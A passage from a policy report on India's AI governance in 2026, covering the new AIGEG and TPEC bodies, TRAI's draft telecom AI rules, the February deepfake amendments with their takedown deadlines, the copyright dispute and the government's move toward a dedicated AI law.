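Both coordinating bodies were still only recommendations in MeitY's explainer of 15 February 2026. The ministry set them up two months later. It renamed the AIGG the AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG), according to Rediff's *India Forms AI Governance Body Led by Ashwini Vaishnaw*, which carried an official statement of 16 April. (IAPP's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* dates the announcement to 13 April.)

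The AIGEG differs from the committee's plan in three main ways. First, the committee had suggested the Principal Scientific Adviser as chair, but the IT minister, Vaishnaw, chairs the group, with Jitin Prasada as vice-chair. This gives the group more political weight and ties it more closely to one ministry.

The group's membership also looks different from the committee's plan, which included regulators such as the competition authority, the Data Protection Board and the Reserve Bank. The members IAPP lists are the Principal Scientific Adviser, the chief economic adviser, the head of NITI Aayog, the top civil servants for telecoms, economic affairs and science, and a representative of the National Security Council Secretariat. None comes from a sector regulator, although the regulators are supposed to do most of the enforcing.

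The AIGEG also has an economic mandate, which the government took from its annual Economic Survey. The group will assess how AI will affect jobs and prepare a roadmap for the next decade. Rediff reports that it will sort uses of AI into "deploy", "pilot" and "defer", based partly on whether the data, skills and laws are ready and whether workers can adjust. "Defer" is a surprising category for a government that had just adopted the principle of Innovation over Restraint. The category may be useful, but a coordinating group's label cannot by itself stop a company from deploying AI.

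MeitY's top civil servant chairs the TPEC. Tech Observer's *MeitY Forms Expert Panel to Guide India’s AI Governance Framework* (2026) names two academic members, Ravindran and Rajat Moona, the director of IIT Gandhinagar. The industry bodies NASSCOM, the Data Security Council of India and MAIT, which represents hardware manufacturers, also have seats. According to the official release quoted in Daily Excelsior's *Govt sets up committee for expert advisory support*, the TPEC's job is to turn technical and policy issues into "actionable insights", while the AIGEG sets strategy.

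Industry holds three of the five seats below the chair, though Tech Observer describes this membership as balancing academic and industry expertise. The Centre for Internet & Society had wanted a cap to prevent industry from having this kind of weight. The committee had also asked for experts in law, public administration and national security, and the list includes no consumer, labour or digital rights group. NASSCOM, which wrote its own voluntary playbook, will help advise the government on whether voluntary measures are enough.

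The AIGEG's terms of reference include studying whether the law needs amendment. Within two weeks of the official statement, senior officials expected the group to push for a unified legal framework for AI companies, including developers of language models and chatbots (Aryan, 2026, *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies*). One unnamed official argued that AI poses different challenges from the ones covered by the rules for internet companies. If these officials were right, the AIGEG was already preparing to go beyond the existing laws that the committee had designed it to coordinate.

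### The telecom regulator's draft

The Telecom Regulatory Authority of India (TRAI) is one of the clearest examples of a sector regulator applying the Guidelines. On 30 October 2026 it released draft guidelines on AI in telecom networks and services. The draft's purpose is the "consistent and responsible implementation" of the Guidelines in the sector, according to an official statement carried in Prokerala's *TRAI releases draft guidelines on responsible use of AI in telecommunication networks* (2026). The draft is based on the seven sutras (Rai, *TRAI & AI*, 2026).

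TRAI turned those broad principles into specific proposed tasks for telecom operators. Operators would adopt board-approved AI policies and classify their systems by risk, according to Free Press Journal's *Human Oversight, Incident Reporting Mandatory*. They would also set up internal AI governance committees (Kumar, 2026, *TRAI proposes AI safety panels at telecom firms*). *India’s TRAI Proposes AI Rules for Applicable Authorized Telecom Entities* (EconoTimes, 2026) adds that systems would need approval before use and operators would have to report critical and high-severity incidents.

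The most useful part of TRAI's proposal would make telecom operators liable for failures of the AI they use, even when they bought it from a vendor, according to Hindustan Times' *TRAI wants telcos to report serious AI failures to the regulator* (2026). In the clinic example, the phone company could not tell the clinic to take its complaint to the software supplier. The proposal gives a simple answer for telecoms to a question the committee had left open for the whole economy.

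These duties are stricter than the voluntary measures in the Guidelines, and they support the committee's argument that a regulator who knows an industry can write more precise rules than those in a general AI law. But TRAI has not always agreed that sector rules are enough. In 2023 it recommended a statutory AI authority and legally binding obligations for high-risk uses in every sector, according to Entrepreneur India.

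The draft was not yet in force in early December, and TRAI's website still listed the consultation as open. TRAI had extended the original 27 November deadline for comments. According to Free Press Journal, the draft also did not specify timelines for reporting incidents. An operator could therefore report a serious failure months later, when the regulator would have little chance to limit the damage.

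### Counting AI incidents

TRAI's incident reports could eventually feed the national database that the committee planned. This central system would be able to query smaller databases run by regulators and other authorised bodies, all using a standard format. Individuals and organisations could report to it, and policymakers would use patterns in the reports to decide which risks needed attention. The database would also securely hold classified intelligence on AI-enabled cyberattacks and disinformation. Companies' complaints procedures would remain separate.

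A standard reporting format needs a single definition of an AI incident, but the Guidelines contain two. The main text cites the OECD's definition, under which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system must lead to actual harm. The glossary covers malfunctions and unintended or unpredictable behaviour that could "potentially" cause harm. If a hospital's system recommends a fatal dose and a nurse notices in time, that is an incident under the glossary but not under the OECD's definition. A scam that uses a properly functioning voice-cloning tool is an incident only under the OECD's definition. A useful database should record both kinds of case, since near misses give a warning before anyone is hurt and scams are already hurting people.

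### The action plan in December 2026

The committee divided its action plan into short-, medium- and long-term items, but set no deadlines and did not assign each item to a responsible body. The closest it came to a timetable was the 9 to 12 months for MeitY's optional compliance schedule. Counted from publication, that period ended on 5 November 2026.

The government made faster progress on infrastructure, another short-term item. AIKosh, its platform for sharing data and models, grew from 1,500 datasets in August 2025 to more than 9,500 by February 2026, according to MeitY. But the government's explainer that February still listed the other short-term items as steps to take. Goemkarponn reported that panellists at a telecom event the same month were still calling for an AI incident database.

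The legal review has moved slowly. In April 2025 the industry department set up a committee on AI and copyright, which completed its first working paper that December. The second was due within two months but was still unfinished in October 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026). MeitY's consultation paper on AI regulation is also late, and Hindustan Times reports that the ministry cited developments in advanced AI models.

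The table gives the latest dated evidence for each item. Those with evidence only from February may have moved since.

| Short-term item | Latest evidence, to 6 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Establish the AIGG and TPEC | Done in April 2026, with the AIGG renamed AIGEG |
| Develop an Indian risk framework | Still to do in February; in October TRAI proposed that telecom operators classify their own systems |
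| Analyse legal gaps and suggest amendments | Under way but late: second copyright paper unfinished in October, consultation paper on AI regulation overdue in December |
| Publish a master circular on existing law | Still to do in February |
| Prepare the groundwork for the incident database | Still to do in February; in October TRAI proposed incident reporting for telecoms |
| Adopt voluntary commitments | Still to do in February |
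| Compliance schedule, which MeitY "may publish" | Optional; the 9 to 12 months ended on 5 November |

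## From deepfake rules to plans for an AI law in 2026

The drafting committee had argued that India could deal with AI by amending its existing laws one at a time, and deepfakes became the first large test of that approach. In October 2025, a few weeks before it published the Guidelines, MeitY released draft amendments to the IT Rules on synthetic media. In early January 2026 it sent the social network X a formal notice over content linked to X's chatbot, Grok, including sexualised images of women and children. X blocked about 3,500 pieces of content and deleted more than 600 accounts, according to ThePrint's *3 hrs to take down content* (2026). MeitY issued the final amendments on 10 February, and they took effect ten days later. They contain India's first binding obligations specific to AI, according to CMS's *AI laws and regulation in India*.

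### What the February amendments require

The new duties concern "synthetically generated information". Vikaspedia, a government portal, gives a two-part definition in *The Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules*. The material must be audio or visual content that someone created or altered with a computer so that it "appears to be real, authentic or true". It must also show a person or event in a way that people are likely to find indistinguishable from the real thing. A clone of a minister's voice meets both tests, while an obvious cartoon of the minister meets neither.

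According to Nishith Desai Associates' *AI generated content and combating deepfakes* (2026), the definition excludes routine editing such as colour correction, the good-faith preparation of documents and teaching materials, and accessibility improvements such as subtitles. These exclusions do not protect anyone who forges a document or materially changes what a recording shows. Text alone is not synthetic content either. The new duties therefore do not apply to a news report invented by a chatbot, although the older rules on unlawful content still do, according to Freshfields' *India targets deepfakes and AI-generated content* (2026).

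The amendments ban some synthetic content, including sexual images of children, intimate images of people who did not consent, forged records, content about obtaining explosives or weapons, and deceptive depictions of real people or events. A service that lets users make or share synthetic media must take "reasonable and appropriate technical measures" to keep this material out. It must label all other synthetic media prominently and, where feasible, embed permanent metadata that identifies the tool used to make it.

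If someone asks an app for a realistic video of a bank's chairman promising to double people's deposits, the app should refuse to make it, and a platform should refuse to carry it. If a film student makes an equally realistic video of a flood in an invented town, the app only has to label it. A comedian's convincing imitation of the prime minister is a harder case, and Nishith Desai Associates expect disputes over satire and re-enactments.

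Before publishing an upload, social media companies with more than five million registered users in India must also ask the user whether it is synthetic, check the answer by technical means and label the upload if it is synthetic.

MeitY also shortened the deadlines for all intermediaries. The three-hour limit starts when an intermediary receives a court order or a reasoned notice from an authorised government officer.

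| Duty | Old limit | New limit |
|---|---|---|
| Remove unlawful content after a court order or government notice | 36 hours | 3 hours |
| Remove intimate or morphed images after a complaint from the person shown | 24 hours | 2 hours |
| Resolve certain other requests to remove content | 72 hours | 36 hours |
| Resolve general complaints | 15 days | 7 days |
| Remind users what happens if they break the rules | Once a year | Every 3 months |

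Some changes from the October draft helped companies. MeitY dropped a requirement that labels cover at least 10 percent of an image or the first 10 percent of an audio clip, and it removed pure text from the definition. Other changes made the rules stricter. The draft covered only services that help users create or alter synthetic content, but the final version also covers services that help users share it, which could include messaging apps and cloud storage. The draft also kept the 36-hour limit, so the public had no chance to comment on the three-hour limit.

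An intermediary that neglects these duties risks losing its immunity under section 79. That is a serious threat to YouTube, which plainly hosts other people's videos, but less so to the maker of an image generator, which may not have immunity to lose. The government has still not settled this. IAPP reports that when MP Manish Tewari asked whether chatbots count as intermediaries, in the parliamentary session that began on 20 July, junior IT minister Jitin Prasada answered that it depends on the service and on what the AI system does.

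### The dispute over three hours

Abhishek Singh, a senior MeitY official who runs the IndiaAI Mission, defended the three-hour limit by pointing to images made with Grok. If a platform takes down such an image after 36 hours, "the damage is done", he told ThePrint. He noted that platforms already remove copyrighted cricket clips within minutes, without waiting for a complaint. One industry expert agreed that the limit was "doable", since platforms meet similar deadlines during elections.

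The cricket comparison is only partly convincing. Software can match a clip against the broadcaster's original, but it has nothing similar to check a post against when the question is whether the post is defamatory or threatens public order. Platforms will have to make such judgments because the three-hour limit is not confined to deepfakes by its wording, as Kahaan Mehta of the Vidhi Centre for Legal Policy pointed out.

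The Internet Freedom Foundation argued that the deadlines rule out meaningful human review and so violate the constitutional right to free expression. In its statement, which appears in NewsClick's *New IT Rules Violate Digital Rights, Undermine Constitutional Protection for Users* (2026), it added that people whose posts are removed often never see the notice or get a hearing. The incentives support the foundation's concern, because a platform could lose its immunity by leaving up a contested post, while the amendments confirm that removing content to comply with the rules does not endanger it.

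The risk grows as more officials can send notices. In October 2025 the government formalised the home ministry's Sahyog portal, through which many agencies and state governments can demand removals "with little transparency and even fewer safeguards", according to Human Rights Watch's *India proposed rules to expand online censorship* (2026).

The foundation also objected that a platform may have to reveal a user's identity to someone who complains as a victim, because the rule itself does not require a court order. This could help a woman find out who faked a nude image of her, but a politician could also use it to unmask an anonymous critic. Vikaspedia says that disclosure would happen only where the law requires it and "in accordance with due process".

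Industry's objections were more practical. T.V. Ramachandran, president of the Broadband India Forum, whose patron members include Meta and Google, said that two or three hours might not be enough for a company's internal checks and approvals. Companies also had only ten days to adapt their systems. MeitY seems to have worked in a hurry. According to The Gazette of India's *Corrigenda* (2026), it had to correct a passage on 26 February that cited the code of criminal procedure but left out the criminal code.

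Some in the industry have suggested a "stop-the-clock" model, in which a platform temporarily restricts a post while it reviews it more fully. This looks like a sensible compromise because it would stop a fake from spreading, as Singh wanted, without forcing the platform to make a final decision in three hours.

The labelling duty requires platforms to detect fakes that users do not declare, but Prateek Waghre of the Tech Global Institute told ThePrint that detection tools are "far from reliable". It is unclear whether a platform that honestly misses a fake would lose its immunity. Nishith Desai Associates warn that cautious platforms may therefore label too much, until viewers stop noticing the labels.

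Victims were still going to court months after the amendments took effect. On 5 August, the Bombay High Court ordered platforms to remove deepfakes that falsely linked the cabinet minister Nitin Gadkari and his family to impropriety over an ethanol-blending programme, according to IAPP. The court asked why platforms had no effective way to deal with clearly abusive material unless the victim went to a judge. The amended rules already required platforms to act on impersonation complaints within two hours. Complaints from people less prominent than Gadkari may well fare worse.

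### Rules without a vote in Parliament

Pattanaik's more basic objection is that a single ministry made these rules and Parliament never voted on them. The two houses can annul rules made under the IT Act but do not have to approve them first. Pattanaik argues that such rules are as easy to reverse as to issue and cites the withdrawn advisory of March 2024.

Control over the immunity also gives MeitY influence beyond the written rules. In mid-2026 the ministry gave WhatsApp three days to explain why its new optional usernames feature should not lead to action under section 79, and asked the company to hold back the Indian launch. IAPP reports that this raised questions about whether the ministry was using the immunity to approve products before launch. The feature did not involve AI, but the method resembled the 2024 advisory.

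MeitY soon proposed amending the rules again, in a draft of 30 March 2026 that it described as "clarificatory and procedural". The Global Network Initiative warns in its *GNI Statement on India's Draft IT Amendment Rules 2026* (2026) that the changes could expand censorship and weaken privacy. According to a blog post by Finnovate (2026), MeitY circulated a proposal on 21 April to require a label to stay clearly visible throughout a synthetic video.

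A continuous label would remain on a ten-second clip cut from the middle of a video, while a label shown only at the start would be lost. But the digital rights group SFLC.in (2026) doubted that permanent labels are technically feasible. The change was still a proposal on 4 July, according to The Pioneer's *Time has come for separate AI law, says IT Secretary* (2026).

### Two committees disagree about copyright

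Copyright was the second test of amending existing laws. The drafting committee favoured an exception for text and data mining, which would let developers copy works to train their models without permission or payment. But the industry department is responsible for copyright law, and its committee reached a different conclusion about a month after MeitY published the Guidelines.

The committee's first working paper, from December 2025, proposed a compulsory licence. Developers could train on any work they had lawful access to, and the owner could not refuse. In return, developers would pay royalties once they earned money from their models. A government-appointed body would set the rates, and a central organisation would collect the money and distribute it to rights holders. NASSCOM, the software trade association, dissented because it wanted a copyright exception instead.

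A novelist could not refuse the use of their work under either the licence or the exception, but would receive some money under the licence. Developers would have legal certainty either way, so for them the dispute is mainly about cost.

On 24 July 2026 the Delhi High Court refused the news agency ANI interim relief against OpenAI. According to IAPP, the court found at this preliminary stage that fair dealing covered OpenAI's storage of ANI's works for training, and that ANI had not shown that ChatGPT substantially reproduced its reports. The ruling made existing law look more favourable to developers than the January subcommittee had thought.

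If that finding survives a full trial, developers will already have much of what the drafting committee wanted, and Parliament would have to amend the Copyright Act to make them pay. The industry department's committee had still not finished its second paper in October. Copyright shows a practical difficulty with amending one law at a time. Different parts of the government can pursue incompatible policies, and someone has to choose between them.

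### How the government's position changed

Vaishnaw, the IT minister, publicly changed position on 11 June 2026, when he called for a new AI law in an interview with the Press Trust of India. His reason was that "the world of AI is very different" from that of 2000, when Parliament passed the IT Act. IAPP noted that he might have meant a section of the long-delayed replacement for that Act, not a separate statute.

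S. Krishnan, MeitY's top civil servant, said at a cybersecurity event on 3 July that new rules under existing laws had dealt with the first concerns about AI, but that "probably the time has come to look at a separate legislation" (Kumar, 2026, *Govt weighs new AI law as evolving technology raises fresh concerns*). On 9 July he announced that the government would start consulting interested groups and drafting a law.

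Cyber risk from the most capable models is one likely reason for the change. In early June the Reserve Bank gave banks until the end of the month to assess gaps in their defences against cyber risks from frontier AI. A deputy governor said regulators and the government were discussing models in the class of Anthropic's Mythos, IAPP reports.

Tiwari (2026), in *India's AI Reckoning*, also points to US restrictions on advanced models. On 12 June the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The order came a day after Vaishnaw's interview, so it cannot explain the interview, but it may have strengthened the case for action by July. It is less clear how an Indian law would help, since Parliament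 cannot make the United States allow the export of a model.

On 8 October Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper within a month, which would be the foundation of a "techno-legal regulatory framework", according to Hindustan Times' *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within a month* (2026). He said that safety was the most important subject and that industry would have to take primary responsibility for dealing with the risks, according to IANS's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026). The paper would also cover a human-first approach, skills and inclusion, according to Aryan's *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within 30 days, says Vaishnaw* (2026). Free Press Journal's *Govt Plans To Release Consultation Paper On AI Regulation Within A Month* (2026) also lists psychological risks among the themes.

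Vaishnaw was firmer on 23 October, when he told a summit in New Delhi that AI's risks now warranted a law. But according to EconoTimes, he set out no draft obligations and did not say why the government had changed its position. This time he promised the paper only "in the coming weeks".

It had not appeared by 6 December, four weeks after the original deadline. MeitY cited developments in advanced AI models, and Hindustan Times noted that the delay came amid global concerns over AI and encryption. One recent cause of those concerns was Google DeepMind's announcement in early November that its AI agents had helped find two weaknesses in an older form of RSA encryption, according to Digg's *Google DeepMind announces AI-assisted research into two weaknesses in legacy 1024-bit RSA* (2026). MeitY's explanation is plausible, since a paper drafted in October might already need revision. But models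 will keep advancing, so the ministry could give the same reason for a delay at any time.

### A reversal or the next step?

Krishnan presented the new position as consistent with the old one, saying he and Vaishnaw had always intended to look at regulation "when the time is right". The Guidelines partly support him, because the drafting committee's conclusion was conditional and its long-term plans included new laws. In addition, the government had ruled out only a law covering every sector, and nobody yet knows how broad the new one would be.

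The committee had expected the government to gather evidence first, through voluntary measures, an incident database and a legal review, but Vaishnaw called for a law before officials had finished this work. The DPDP Act, one of the existing laws the committee had relied on, does not take full effect until 13 May 2027.

Vaishnaw pointed to the age of the IT Act, but the committee had made the same point in November 2025 and still decided against a new law. Krishnan's point about new threats is a stronger reason to reconsider, because the committee had based its conclusion on "the current assessment of risks". However, the government has not published a new assessment showing how the risks have changed.

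The Guidelines therefore allowed for a new law, but the government did not follow the committee's route to one. Within six months, officials went from avoiding new laws unless "absolutely necessary" to calling for one, which can fairly be called a reversal of policy. They have not abandoned sector regulation, however. On 24 June the Reserve Bank published draft guidance on model risk that covers AI systems, including those that lenders buy from outside suppliers.

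### What people want from the law

Vaishnaw has said that the government is talking to industry and will try to balance innovation with regulation. The dispute over the February amendments suggests that companies will ask for workable deadlines, time to adapt and a proper consultation. *Trust Traceability and Transparency* (2026), from the American Chamber of Commerce in India, accepts that the intent of those amendments was sound but finds operational and legal problems in several provisions.

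The Internet Freedom Foundation agrees that AI needs regulation but objects to the government using AI as a reason to expand its censorship powers. A law that imposed audits on companies but also made it easier for officials to remove speech would meet only half of its demands.

Others want duties that apply before anyone is hurt. An article in The Sunday Guardian proposes requiring providers of high-risk systems and large general-purpose models to assess and document the risks before deployment, after significant updates and when serious incidents occur. This would go well beyond the February amendments, which cover only one kind of AI output. It would also give regulators and courts records to examine when someone claims a system harmed them.

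Tiwari wants the law to protect workers, and recommends that India study the EU's AI Act, which sorts systems by risk, and South Korea's comprehensive law. Vaishnaw's focus on skills overlaps only partly with protecting workers. Training may help a clerk find another job, but it would not give a delivery worker the right to challenge a pay cut made by an algorithm.

Pattanaik would also borrow the EU's risk-based design, but his main demand is that the law hold the state to the same standard as business. He observes that almost all of India's existing measures target platforms and private companies, and that they would not have helped the widow in Telangana who lost her rations. This gap may soon matter more, because ministries have sent MeitY about 762 suggestions for using AI, according to IAPP. In October, Vaishnaw put the primary responsibility on industry. A law limited to industry could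 regulate the company that sold software to a welfare department but still let the department cut off a family without giving a reason.
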